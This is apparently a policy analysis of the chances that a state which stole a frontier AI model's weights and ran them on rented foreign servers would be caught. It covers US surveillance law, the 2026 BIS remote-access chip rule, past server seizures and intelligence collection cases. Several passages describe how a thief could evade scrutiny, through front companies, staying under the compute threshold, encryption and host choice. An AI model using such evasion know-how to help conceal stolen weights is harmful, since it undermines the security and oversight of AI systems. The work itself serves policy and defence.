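Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is better suited to finding a foreign spy service because it does not depend on a crime. Each year a special court reviews the government's certifications, which set out what intelligence the agencies may collect and how they choose their targets. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes how the attorney general and the director of national intelligence then send written directives that compel communications providers to help. The agencies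 may target only non-Americans whom they reasonably believe to be outside the United States, and they do not need a separate court order for each target.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), orders and directives issued before then stay valid until their own expiry dates. The court approved the latest certifications on 17 March 2026, so they last until March 2027. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute that wants tighter limits on the surveillance, cites a precedent from 2008, when Yahoo refused to comply with a directive during a gap between two versions of the law and the court ruled that the directive still bound it.

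Companies may test that ruling again. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reported that some lawmakers feared a long interruption while courts heard such challenges, though advocates on all sides expected the challenges to fail. In November the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* (2026). He still wanted a quick renewal so that providers would not start refusing to comply. The House voted in April to extend the law to April 2029, but in June the Senate voted 52 to 47 against taking up that bill. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, describes an unresolved dispute over whether to attach a renewal to the annual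 defense bill.

If Congress does nothing, from March 2027 the agencies will need individual orders under Title I of the same act. Those require probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A foreign spy service qualifies by definition, so the agencies could still get an order against an account they had already linked to one. They would find it harder to follow many suspected accounts at once or to come across a server they did not know about.

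Both American laws are weak against a careful thief, who can choose operators without American ties. Speedmatrix, its landlord YTL and the cable route that Alibaba allegedly used were all outside the United States. Section 702 also lacks a clause like the CLOUD Act's on data held abroad, so a directive's reach into a foreign data center is less certain. In 2024, however, Congress widened Section 702's definition of a provider to include companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which can cover a data center's owner as well as a phone or email company.

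### The remote access rule

An operator that avoids American companies still depends on American chips. One in Johor with no American office, for example, can ignore an American warrant but cannot easily do without Nvidia's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, used that dependence as leverage in its interim final rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026.

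Under the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips are going to a data center that serves certain customers above a threshold. The renter does not need one. These customers are companies based in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country (the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea), or companies whose ultimate parent is based there. The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. Hong Kong counts as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so companies based there are covered too.

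The duty also falls on operators. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS treats a switch from permitted to restricted customers as a new transfer of the chips, even if the operator had no part in importing them. An operator that already provides "significant" computing to restricted companies has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. If it continues without one, it may face export restrictions. WilmerHale notes that the rule neither defines "significant" nor identifies the existing prohibition that the license would lift, although BIS appears to have the threshold in mind.

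The customer checks may matter more to a thief than the license. A chip seller must obtain information about how the data center screens its customers and be able to give it to BIS. The screening must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. If the data center will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises operators to go further by asking customers what they use the computing for and writing audit and termination rights into contracts. Operators that follow this advice will have records that did not exist when Speedmatrix signed its leases, and an investigator would later ask for them.

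The rule's legal basis is disputed. BIS had previously advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it authority over such services but which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether BIS has the power to impose every part of the rule. It also observes that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, which it takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

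BIS also claims that part of the ban dates from 2023. It now reads that year's control on chips exported "for an entity" in a restricted country as covering any data center where such an entity uses more than half of the computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the preamble's statement that the control "is not, and has never been limited" to direct deliveries. In May 2026, however, BIS told genuine data center operators in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that, "until further notice", that month's guidance on these customers did not require them to stop using their chips. Operators who relied on this advice have a reasonable complaint, and some may sue or ask for changes before comments close on 19 January 2027. A court that struck down the rule would remove the threshold and most of the new checks,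 but it would not affect the host government's powers.

### How much computing the threshold allows

The threshold is 12,000,000 units of aggregate TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip power in US export rules), which works out to about 750 H100 chips. For one chip, the formula is

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-accumulate operations (in trillions per second) × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion of these operations a second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. Dividing the limit of 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so the 758th chip puts a data center over it, as National Law Review (2026) also calculates. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, more than twice that limit.

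The sixteen H100s that run one copy of a trillion-parameter model have a combined TPP of 16 × 15,832 = 253,312, about 2% of the threshold.

| Use | Chips | Aggregate TPP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 16 H100 | 253,312 | 2.1% |
| 47 copies | 752 H100 | 11.9 million | 99% |
| Mass use (625 copies) | 10,000 H100 | 158 million | 13 times |
| ByteDance's reported deployment in Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | 1.3 billion | 108 times |

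One copy therefore falls far below the limit, and even 47 copies would fit under it. Renting chips for all 47 would cost about $20 million a year at $3 per chip per hour. That many copies would support a large team of analysts or hackers, but not the mass use that Ord expects to make up most of the cost of AI. Mass use would far exceed the limit, so it needs an operator that seeks a license, breaks the rule or fails to realize who its customer is.

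A thief using only a few chips is more exposed than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, BIS adds up the computing that all restricted companies receive at a data center, and counts linked sites together. Sixteen chips in a building where ByteDance rents thousands would therefore be at a site whose operator BIS already expects to seek a license and explain its customers. Second, the older control depends on the share of a data center that a restricted company uses, and seems to have no minimum size. At a very small operator, sixteen chips could be more than half of the total. The rule therefore puts some pressure on a thief at both crowded and tiny sites, although it was aimed at companies that rent on a far larger scale.

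### Government agencies, front companies and the weights themselves

The BIS threshold applies to "companies", and a ministry or spy service may not count as one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the restricted customers more broadly, as entities located in those countries or owned or controlled by people or entities there, which would include an agency. Other controls may fill part of the gap. Since 2021, US rules have restricted exports to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and several other countries, and have limited the support Americans can give them. When BIS wrote those rules, it defined such users as intelligence organisations of the armed forces, so the rules may not cover China's civilian Ministry of State Security.

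In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS also warned that supplying data centers that train models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries raises a suspicion of weapons or military-intelligence use (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025). The warning covered training, but a thief with finished weights needs only to run inference.

The question of agencies probably matters little in practice, because a spy service would be unlikely to rent in its own name. It would use a front company, which the rule covers well on paper. Ownership checks extend to indirect control, and Holland & Knight notes that the rule also covers a customer outside the restricted countries that supplies models to a company inside them. But an operator can only screen the owners it can find. A firm registered in Malaysia with a local director may pass a check made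 in good faith, especially if it wants two servers and pays on time. Katten lists opaque reseller arrangements and China-controlled affiliates among the signs that can bring a site under the rule, but few operators will investigate small orders that deeply.

The operator has little reason to ask about the weights, because no US export rule now covers weights as such. The AI Diffusion Rule included an export control on the weights of the most advanced closed models, but BIS has removed it. While that control was on the books, moving such weights to a foreign server without a license could have been an export offence in itself, although BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The removal changes little for a thief, who would not have applied for a license anyway, but it allows the operator to concentrate its customer checks on ownership and computing power.

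The Economic Espionage Act of 1996, one of the main American laws against such theft, makes it a crime to steal a trade secret to benefit a foreign government, or to receive or possess one knowing it was stolen. The act applies abroad if part of the offence took place in the United States, as it normally would in a theft from an American developer. An operator could face charges if it knew it was hosting a stolen model, but would have a good defence if it did not. Operators are therefore legally safer if they know less about their customers' files, which works against the purpose of the customer checks.

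### Whether an order needs a tip first

One objection to the argument about compulsion is that operators rarely know which models their customers run, so a government must already suspect the right customer before it can use its powers. A magistrate will not authorise a search of every data center in Johor, and a request to Malaysia's attorney general has to describe an offence and a place.

The objection is right about warrants and formal requests. One can write the probability of compulsion abroad as

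*p* = *s* × *f* × *o*

where *s* is the chance that someone suspects the theft or the customer, *f* is the chance that investigators then find the right operator, and *o* is the chance that an order succeeds before the thief has left. If each were one in two, *p* would be one in eight. Nobody has measured these chances, and the example only shows how quickly the risk shrinks when an order depends on several steps.

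But the tip can come from someone other than the operator. The developer may notice the theft in its own security logs, which raises *s* without anyone inspecting a foreign server. Customer checks raise *f*, because sellers and data centers must now gather ownership information whether or not anyone suspects a theft. An investigation into something else, such as the chip diversion inquiry at Megaspeed, can also lead investigators to the records of an unrelated tenant, so a thief takes on more risk by renting from a company already under suspicion.

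Section 702 weakens the objection further because the agencies can choose a target for its intelligence value, without suspecting that it has stolen a model. If they already monitor a foreign spy service's account and the account holder logs in to a rented server through an American provider, the surveillance can supply the tip. This only works while the target uses a provider that the directives reach. If a spy service communicates entirely through Chinese and Malaysian companies, the Americans would have to wait for it to make a mistake or get in without a provider's help.

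An order can succeed even after the thief has gone. Deleting the weights and ending the lease may keep them from investigators, but the operator still has the contract, payment records and login addresses. Investigators who learn of a theft a year later can use those records to link a front company to its owner. By then the order would not slow the thief's work or cut its access to the model, but it could expose the thief's role in the theft and every other server the front company had rented.

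## Police and court records: what a seizure costs the thief

An operator's paperwork can identify a customer, and the machines may also contain the customer's files and a record of what the customer did with them. No public case involves stolen weights, so the closest evidence comes from servers that state hackers and criminals rented for other work. Police have gained access to many such servers. Most of the groups that used them could replace the equipment, but recovering from what investigators learned was harder.

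### The GRU's rented servers, 2016

The most detailed public account of a spy service renting servers abroad concerns the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In July 2018 a US grand jury charged eleven GRU officers over the hacking of Democratic Party organisations before the 2016 election, and a twelfth over the hacking of a state election board and an election software supplier. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), the officers leased a server in Arizona to control malware on the party's computers and a computer in Illinois to receive stolen documents. They also leased a server in Malaysia to host DCLeaks, a website where they published some of what they stole.

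The officers used false names, nonsense addresses and hundreds of email accounts, and paid mainly in bitcoin. But anyone can read bitcoin's ledger, and the officers paid for different parts of the operation from the same funds. On 14 March 2016 they bought a VPN account, which hides a user's internet address. On 28 April they used the rest of that money to lease the Malaysian server. They later used the VPN to log in to the Twitter account of Guccifer 2.0, supposedly a lone Romanian hacker. The payments therefore connected the website and the invented hacker, which the officers had presented as separate.

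The prosecutors put the laundered money at a little over $95,000. Renting servers to run one copy of a trillion-parameter model for a year would cost about $420,000, more than four times as much. A thief that paid this way would have to move larger sums through the same kind of channel, and operators look harder at customers who rent AI servers than at those who rent small web servers.

Around 20 June 2016 the officers deleted logs from the Arizona server, including its login history. Prosecutors could still describe what the officers had done there on particular days, such as monitoring one employee's keystrokes and screen over eight hours on 14 April. They did not disclose whether they had recovered the logs, got a copy from the host or used another source. They also did not say how far any of the hosts cooperated.

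Using a server in one's own country does not guarantee privacy. On 15 June, between 4:19 and 4:56 in the afternoon, officers used a Moscow server managed by the GRU to search for certain English phrases. Guccifer 2.0's first post, about two hours later, contained many of them. Prosecutors learned the phrases and the times, though possibly from a search company's records and not from the server. A model that runs entirely on domestic servers sends less to outside companies, so its user would be safer than the GRU officers were.

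The party organisations noticed the break-ins in May 2016, about a month after the hackers started using the Arizona server. DCLeaks stayed online until around March 2017, and the charges came more than a year after that, when the servers had already served their purpose. The GRU did lose its deniability, since the charges gave the officers' names, ranks and units, and the street addresses of two of their buildings. Guccifer 2.0 had still been denying any link to the Russian government in January 2017.

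### LockBit and Operation Endgame

The LockBit group supplied other criminals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It had run for about four years and taken at least $120 million in ransoms when police struck in February 2024, according to NetSec.News' *LockBit Ransomware Operation Disrupted by Law Enforcement; Decryptor Released*. In the police action, Operation Cronos, authorities disabled 34 servers spread over eight countries, five of them in continental Europe and the others Britain, the United States and Australia. Eurojust (2024), the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, also announced two arrests, in Poland and Ukraine.

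Police had access to LockBit's main platform for several months before they closed it, according to OCCRP's *International Operation Targets Notorious LockBit Ransomware Group*. They apparently got in through a flaw in PHP, a common programming language for websites, so they did not need the hosts' help to start watching. For a thief running a stolen model, months of such access would be worse than the closure, because the thief would keep entering prompts while investigators copied them.

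Investigators also found data from victims who had paid LockBit to delete it, according to the National Crime Agency's *NCA leads international investigation targeting world's most harmful ransomware group*. A thief who stops using a rented server must likewise trust the operator to wipe the disks.

LockBit's operators said they had backup servers that did not use PHP and that police could not touch, according to Silicon UK's *Two Arrested In LockBit Ransomware Gang Takedown*. SC Media's *Global LockBit crackdown leads to server sequestration, arrests* reports that police seized nine more servers and arrested four people in a later phase. One of those arrested ran a bulletproof hosting service, which promises customers it will ignore complaints and police requests.

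Europol, the EU's police agency, coordinates Operation Endgame, a continuing series of raids on the servers behind common malware. Police took down 1,025 servers between 10 and 14 November 2025, according to the Europol announcement *End of the game for cybercrime infrastructure* (Dissent, 2025). The main target was Rhadamanthys, a password-stealing program that criminals had been selling since 2022. TechRadar's *Operation Endgame 3.0 push takes down more cybercrime servers, disrupting criminal gangs* describes the servers as taken down or disrupted, so police may not have seized all 1,025 machines. It adds that some malware targeted in earlier rounds, such as DanaBot, had come back. The published accounts focus on the malware and its victims, and contain little about how much the hosts helped.

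The seized servers held logs of stolen data, and DIVD, a Dutch group of volunteer security researchers, used them to warn people whose passwords were in the logs (DIVD, *Victim Notification Operation Endgame S03E01*, 2025). A further round in June 2026 recovered 27 million stolen logins (Fadilpašić, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*, 2026). A thief's prompts could be used the same way. If a spy service had asked a stolen model for help breaking into named companies, whoever held the prompts could warn those companies.

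### When the host is the suspect

The most useful recent case for a renter is Dutch. On 18 May 2026 the Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, arrested two men who ran the linked hosting companies WorkTitans and MIRhosting, and seized more than 800 servers. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site, traces the machines to Stark Industries, a host that the EU had called a staging ground for Russian intelligence agencies' cyber operations. Stark began trading on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine. The EU sanctioned it on 20 May 2025, but news of the sanctions had leaked almost two weeks earlier, and the equipment moved to WorkTitans in the meantime. *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that FIOD considers WorkTitans a front for the sanctioned owners.

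The owner of MIRhosting denies evading sanctions or supporting cybercrime. His company says it had received no complaints or official requests about misuse of its network before the press coverage. If that is true, the company had no warning to pass on to its customers.

After the raid, WorkTitans told its customers, including ordinary tenants and any hackers among them, that it could not recover the data on the seized servers. FIOD's charges concerned sanctions, so police did not need to suspect a tenant before taking the server it used. A thief could lose its server in the same way because of something its host or a neighbouring customer had done. Investigators would then have the thief's disks without having looked for them, though they might never examine them closely enough to recognise a model.

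In another Dutch case, the host, Virtualine, refused to cooperate. It advertised hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities", and in June 2025 it boasted on a criminal forum about the complaints it had ignored. In January 2026 authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia complained to it about a site that sold sexual images of minors (Martin, 2026, *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*). In October Dutch police seized dozens of its physical servers, which took hundreds of virtual servers offline. They also obtained data on more than 3,000 customers, and the FBI could trace some payments to particular criminal groups, according to Cybernews' *Bulletproof hosting provider taken offline in crackdown*.

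Virtualine's refusal kept its customers online for longer, but when the police raided it they took everything. A respectable cloud company would more likely give investigators only the records of the customer they were pursuing. In June 2026, for example, US authorities seized a single rented cloud account that the Huione Group, a Cambodian financial company, had used to move fraud proceeds (The Washington Times (2026)). A thief has to choose between a host that will hand over its records when a court asks and a host that is more likely to be raided.

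Hosts are safest in countries that will not help the victim state. In July 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three Russians behind Media Land, a St Petersburg company that allegedly rented servers to hackers who attacked organisations in 21 American states. The prosecutors could only charge the three in absentia, and the State Department offered $10 million for information, according to The Insider's *США предъявили обвинения россиянам, причастным к кибератакам на американские учреждения*. But Russia is under the US chip embargo and has few advanced chips to rent. Malaysia and the Gulf states have the chips, but none of the police forces listed in Cronos or the November round of Endgame came from either place, so the seizure record is little guide to how their police would behave.

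### Chinese hackers and seized domains

American authorities have had less success against Chinese state-linked hackers, partly because much of the equipment and all the people are in China. In August 2026 they seized internet domains behind QTRouter, a network of hijacked devices and leased virtual servers that made attacks from China appear to come from elsewhere. The hackers had written the domains into their software, so the seizure disabled the tool (GovTech Review, *US DoJ and FBI seize Chinese hacking platforms*). The FBI dated the campaign to at least 2018 (eSecurity Planet, *FBI Seizes Domains Behind China-Linked Hacking Operation*, 2026).

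In October the FBI seized seven more domains allegedly used by hackers working for Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company. It had dismantled the company's network of more than 200,000 infected devices in September 2024. Some of the company's tools stayed online afterwards, and prosecutors have announced no charges, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*. One tool was still running in March 2026 (Help Net Security's *FBI disrupts Flax Typhoon hacking tools used in global cyberattacks* (2026)).

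An inference server depends less on a domain name, since its few users can connect to a numerical address. The cases matter more because they suggest that such operations can persist. The company kept working after it lost its network and after the United States sanctioned it in January 2025, so public exposure alone did not make its Chinese government customers drop it.

### Seizures of the chips themselves

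Police also seize AI chips over illegal exports. In December 2025 US prosecutors in Texas unsealed a case against Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, who had pleaded guilty that October. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they used false shipping records to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At Speedmatrix's price of about $30,600 per chip, that is roughly 5,200 chips. The Cipher Brief reports that investigators traced more than $50 million in payments from China and seized over $50 million in hardware and cash. The seizures relate to a wider smuggling network, so dividing them by the $160 million would not give the share of chips that police caught.

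In February 2025 prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to Dell and Supermicro about who would end up with servers the companies supplied. Police had searched 22 places and arrested nine people. K Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, put the value of the servers at about $390 million and said they had gone on to Malaysia, though he did not know whether that was their final destination. The authorities did not accuse the men of running any particular model.

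Chips that police seize in transit contain no weights or prompts, so the buyer loses money and time but few secrets. A thief who rents doesn't lose the hardware either. But if police seize working servers as evidence of smuggling, they also get the disks, so an export case against an operator can give police a thief's files even when nobody suspected the thief. Thieves therefore have good reason to avoid operators with chips of doubtful origin, although those operators may be the most willing to rent to them.

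### What a thief who holds weights would lose

After a seizure, the thief would still have the model, because a 1,000 GB file fits on an ordinary hard drive and any sensible thief would keep a copy at home. Legitimate companies also recover from backups. The Russian IT company ITG said that Dutch authorities cut the power to its equipment in an Amsterdam data center on 15 September 2026. According to The Insider's *Russian IT firm ITG says it is exiting NATO countries*, the company then began restoring customers' data from backups at new sites without waiting to get the machines back.

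The thief would lose its service until it found other chips. If it had paid a month's rent in advance at $3 per chip per hour, it would lose at most about $35,000 on two servers, which are easy to replace. With 10,000 chips, the loss could reach $22 million, and finding another operator of that size could take months. The thief would also have to assume that police had studied how it paid and connected, and change both next time.

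How much the logs would reveal depends on the thief's software. Some inference programs write every prompt and answer to disk, while others keep only counts and error messages. Even counts show when people worked and how heavily they used the model. The weights pass through the chips' memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. If the thief had encrypted the copy on disk, investigators who unplugged the machines could be left with a file they could not read. They would do better to copy the memory while a machine is still running, but they would have to know that the machine matters.

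If investigators did get a readable file, the developer could compare it with its own, number by number. A match would be much stronger evidence than the model's answers, which a similar model might also give. It would establish that someone had stolen the model but not who. To identify the thief, investigators would need the payments, the logins or the content of the prompts, as they did with the GRU. A careful thief could therefore still plausibly deny involvement after a match.

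The harm from a seizure depends on the thief. A company that had hidden the theft would fear lawsuits and sanctions, so proof alone could ruin it. A spy service whose government routinely denies spying might care more about the seized prompts, which could reveal its targets and sources. Proof matters less if the victim state already blames the thief, though it may still persuade allies who would not accept a secret assessment.

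### How long the operations lasted, and which ones are missing

Several of the operations ran for years before police or prosecutors moved against their equipment.

| Operation | Running since | Main action | Time before action |
|---|---|---|---|
| LockBit | about 2020 | February 2024 | about 4 years |
| Stark Industries, later WorkTitans | February 2022 | May 2026 | 4 years 3 months |
| Virtualine | 2022 | October 2026 | about 4 years |
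| Integrity Technology's scanning tool | April 2022 or earlier | October 2026 | at least 4½ years |
| QTRouter's operators | 2018 or earlier | August 2026 | about 8 years |

The dates refer to the whole operation, and a particular server may have lasted for much less time. Still, one can use them for a rough estimate. If the chance of seizure is the same every month and the average wait is *m* years, the probability of a seizure within *t* years is

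*p* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

With *m* at four years, *p* is about 12% for six months and 22% for a year. Six months is a sensible period because a stolen model loses much of its value once better ones appear, and before the new US rule Moonshot AI expected about that long between its major releases. The 12% figure is probably too high for operations like these, because the average leaves out those that police never found, which would lengthen it. It may be too low for a stolen frontier model, since the victim state would probably search harder for that than for a fraud ring.

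The larger problem is that nearly all these operations had victims who knew they had been harmed. LockBit locked its victims' files and demanded money. NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that used the WorkTitans servers, flooded government and bank websites until they failed. Police disrupted over 100 of the group's computer systems in July 2025, according to ABC News' *Europol-coordinated global operation takes down pro-Russian cybercrime network*, but it carried on, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Вилучили 800 серверів і заарештували піаніста*. Investigations can be slow even when victims complain. A German-led investigation of a €4 million investment fraud had been going for four years when police seized more than 100 servers in November 2026, according to Muncaster's (2026) *Police Seize 100+ Servers After Four-Year Investment Fraud Investigation*.

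A stolen model that answers analysts' questions has no victim of that kind. The only injured party is the developer, which may not know of the theft. To the operator, the work looks like any other customer's inference. If the thief uses the model to attack other computers, the victims will complain, but investigators starting from their networks will first reach the machine that launched the attack, which may not be the one running the model. Seizure is therefore probably much less likely when a stolen model only answers questions than it was for the operations in the table, though nobody has the count of such cases needed to estimate the chance.

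Public records also omit some operations that investigators found. Prosecutors charged the Media Land defendants in late 2024 but kept the indictment sealed until July 2026. An intelligence service that finds a useful server may never seize it.

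## Disclosed intelligence operations: access by the victim state and re-theft

Intelligence services rarely announce that they have entered a foreign server. Outsiders learn of it from leaked documents, from security companies that notice intruders, and from a few official warnings. This evidence over-represents American agencies, because a contractor leaked their files, and hackers whom Western companies track.

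### What the victim state can reach on foreign soil

In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying data that Google and Yahoo sent between their own data centers. The agencies took the data from fibre-optic cables and did not have to enter a building. According to The Washington Post's *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say*, the British operators of the interception site let the NSA submit 100,000 search terms, more than twice as many as it used in PRISM, its programme for collecting data from American internet companies. DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013) cites a January 2013 NSA document with a count of around 181 million records from the operation, code-named MUSCULAR. The Christian Science Monitor's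 *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers* explains that the secret court reviewing Section 702 surveillance had no say in the operation because the interception took place outside the United States.

The evidence for MUSCULAR is strong because the Post had the NSA's own documents and interviewed officials who knew of the work. The many outlets that repeated the story add little evidence because they relied on the Post.

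Google and Yahoo sent much of their traffic over these private links unencrypted, and both moved to encrypt it after the disclosure. A spy service running a stolen model would encrypt its connection to a rented server from the start, so a tap on the cable would reveal only the addresses at each end, the times and the amounts of data. Those records could still give an eavesdropper reason to examine the server if the address at the other end belonged to a known foreign spy unit. Alibaba's data allegedly traveled from Malaysia through Singapore to China, a route that gives an eavesdropper several places to listen.

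A service can also own the company that supplies the equipment. Crypto AG, a Swiss firm, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for $5.75 million in 1970, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. They controlled its hiring, weakened the algorithms in its machines and steered its sales. This let them follow Egypt's negotiating positions in the 1978 peace talks with Israel and read more than 19,000 Iranian messages from the Iran-Iraq war. The CIA became the sole owner in June 1994, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of encryption that contributed to the investigation.

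This is the best documented of the cases. In February 2020, almost fifty years after the purchase, reporters from the Post and from German and Swiss television published an account based on internal histories by the two services. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later confirmed its main points. Some customers had been suspicious much earlier. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman in 1992 and held him for months, but soon resumed buying the machines, according to Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*. The Soviet Union and China never bought them. So the two states that most resemble today's likeliest thieves were careful about foreign equipment, while Iran, which had fewer alternatives, accepted it even after a warning.

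For a hosted model, the equivalent supplier would be the company operating the servers. An intelligence service that secretly owned such a company could read its contracts, payments and logins, and control its machines, without breaking into anything. It could probably afford one, since Crypto AG's purchase price is equivalent to about $50 million today, and ByteDance's Malaysian operator, Aolani, owned hardware worth about $100 million before their deal. The FBI disclosed in 2021 that it had used the same method, secretly running ANOM, a supplier of supposedly secure phones to criminals, and reading the messages. No public case involves a rental company for AI chips, and the service would have to guess which operator a thief would choose. But a service setting a trap would offer low prices and ask few questions, which would appeal to a thief looking for such an operator.

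The host country's intelligence service can also give the victim state access. In the mid-1990s the NSA learned that a major cable under Copenhagen carried calls and messages to and from countries such as China and Russia. It could hardly tap the cable without Danish help, so it asked the Danish military intelligence service, the FE, for access, according to Electrospaces' *Danish military intelligence uses XKEYSCORE to tap cables* (2020), a signals intelligence blog's summary of a Danish newspaper's investigation. The Americans later supplied XKEYSCORE, the NSA's system for processing and searching intercepted data, and the FE built a data center near Copenhagen to house it.

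Denmark did not fully control how the NSA used the access. According to Electrospaces, citing the broadcaster DR, an FE employee found that the NSA had searched for Denmark's foreign and finance ministries and for Terma, a Danish defence company. The NSA may have wanted to learn about Denmark's purchase of fighter jets. According to The Times of Israel's *US reported to have spied on Merkel, European allies with Danish help*, a secret FE report of May 2015 described American spying through Denmark on the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, and other politicians, including their calls, text messages and internet searches.

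The cooperation is well documented, but the choice of targets is less so. According to The Record's *NSA spied on European politicians through Danish telecommunications hub*, DR relied on nine anonymous sources with access to the FE's classified information, the report itself remains secret, and Danish and NSA officials declined to comment. In 2021 a Danish commission found no grounds to criticise the FE, but it kept most of its reasoning secret.

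The Danish case suggests that a host government's goodwill protects a thief only against activity the government knows about and controls. A minister may promise to leave a customer alone while the country's intelligence service passes the customer's traffic to a partner. Denmark is a NATO ally of the United States, so the case is a better guide to European hosts than to Malaysia or the Gulf states.

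| Route | Prompts and answers | Weights | The customer's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap on the network | Unreadable if the thief encrypts them and keeps the keys safe | The same, and only while the file is moving | Addresses, times and amounts of data |
| Control of the operator | Readable, unless confidential computing keeps the operator out | The same | Contract, payments and logins |
| Help from the host's service | As with a tap, plus whatever a search of the building yields | The same | Company records, and the calls and messages of local staff |

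### Spying on other spies

None of these operations mainly targeted material that another spy service had stolen. Services do seek such material, though, through fourth-party collection. *Walking in your enemy's shadow* (Guerrero-Saade and Raiu, 2017) explains the name by how information reaches an agency. An agency gathers first-party material itself, receives second-party material from allies, gets third-party material through companies such as internet providers, and takes fourth-party material from a rival service's hacking operation.

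An agency can passively collect data a rival has stolen by intercepting it on its way from the victims to the rival's servers, or from those servers back to the rival. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu mention the company that hosts a server as one possible source of access. If the rival encrypts the data, the agency can try to steal the keys, which are often stored on a machine that is easier to attack than the encryption.

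In active collection, the agency breaks into the rival's server and installs software that can record everything the rival's staff do there, copy their tools and files, and look for other intruders. The software can also plant tracking code in files that the staff will take back to their own offices. If the server hosted a stolen model, the agency would get the prompts, the answers and perhaps the weights, and might also reach computers in the thief's own offices.

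Even a powerful agency has limited time and money. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu expect it to check first whether it already has a suitable break-in tool, a stolen password, a cooperative company or an ally with access. If it does not, it may drop a target it wants but does not need. A victim state looking for its stolen frontier model would probably spend much more than usual, but it would still need to know which server to attack.

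Once the victim state knows about the server, it may be easier to break into than one would expect of a spy service. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu write that people who are good at breaking into computers are often careless with their own. Lumen, an American network company that tracks state hackers, says that such groups avoid modern security products because these have exposed their secret tools. The groups also routinely delete their logs, which makes it harder for them to notice an intruder. A thief with stolen weights would have a similar reason to avoid security software, since a product that sends reports to its maker could also send evidence of the model.

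Leaked NSA documents describe the agency collecting data that other states' spies had stolen. Techdirt's *Snowden Documents Show NSA Can't Keep Its Eyes On Its Own Papers* (2015), quoting the German magazine Der Spiegel, describes how the NSA investigated a 2009 breach that affected US Defense Department staff. The agency traced the attack to China and gained access to the results of other Chinese operations, including data stolen from the United Nations. It then kept reading as the Chinese hackers collected more. In another case, an NSA employee wrote that the agency found South Korean spying software on North Korean officials' computers and copied what the South Koreans were collecting. The employee added that the NSA then stepped up its own work against North Korea because it did not want to depend on "an untrusted actor". As far as anyone has established, the documents are authentic,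 but they are internal accounts by people reporting their own successes.

While investigating a hacking campaign called NetTraveler, Kaspersky, the Russian security company where Guerrero-Saade and Raiu worked, obtained a copy of the disk from one of the hackers' main servers. It contained a backdoor that the hackers did not need, since they already controlled the machine. The backdoor required no password, so anyone who found it could have used it. Guerrero-Saade and Raiu believe another group installed it to keep access to the server or the stolen data, but they could not identify the group.

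Researchers and governments have tied the largest known cases to a Russian group called Turla. In October 2019, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the NSA jointly reported that Turla had taken over systems belonging to Iranian state-linked hackers. It copied their files, lists of active victims, passwords and recordings of what they typed. It also took the code needed to build some of their tools, so it no longer depended on their servers. The two agencies judged that the Iranians were almost certainly unaware that Turla was using their tools. The public evidence is about as strong as it gets for such an operation, because two governments formally backed the findings and the security company Symantec separately described one of the attacks, though the agencies did not publish all the underlying data.

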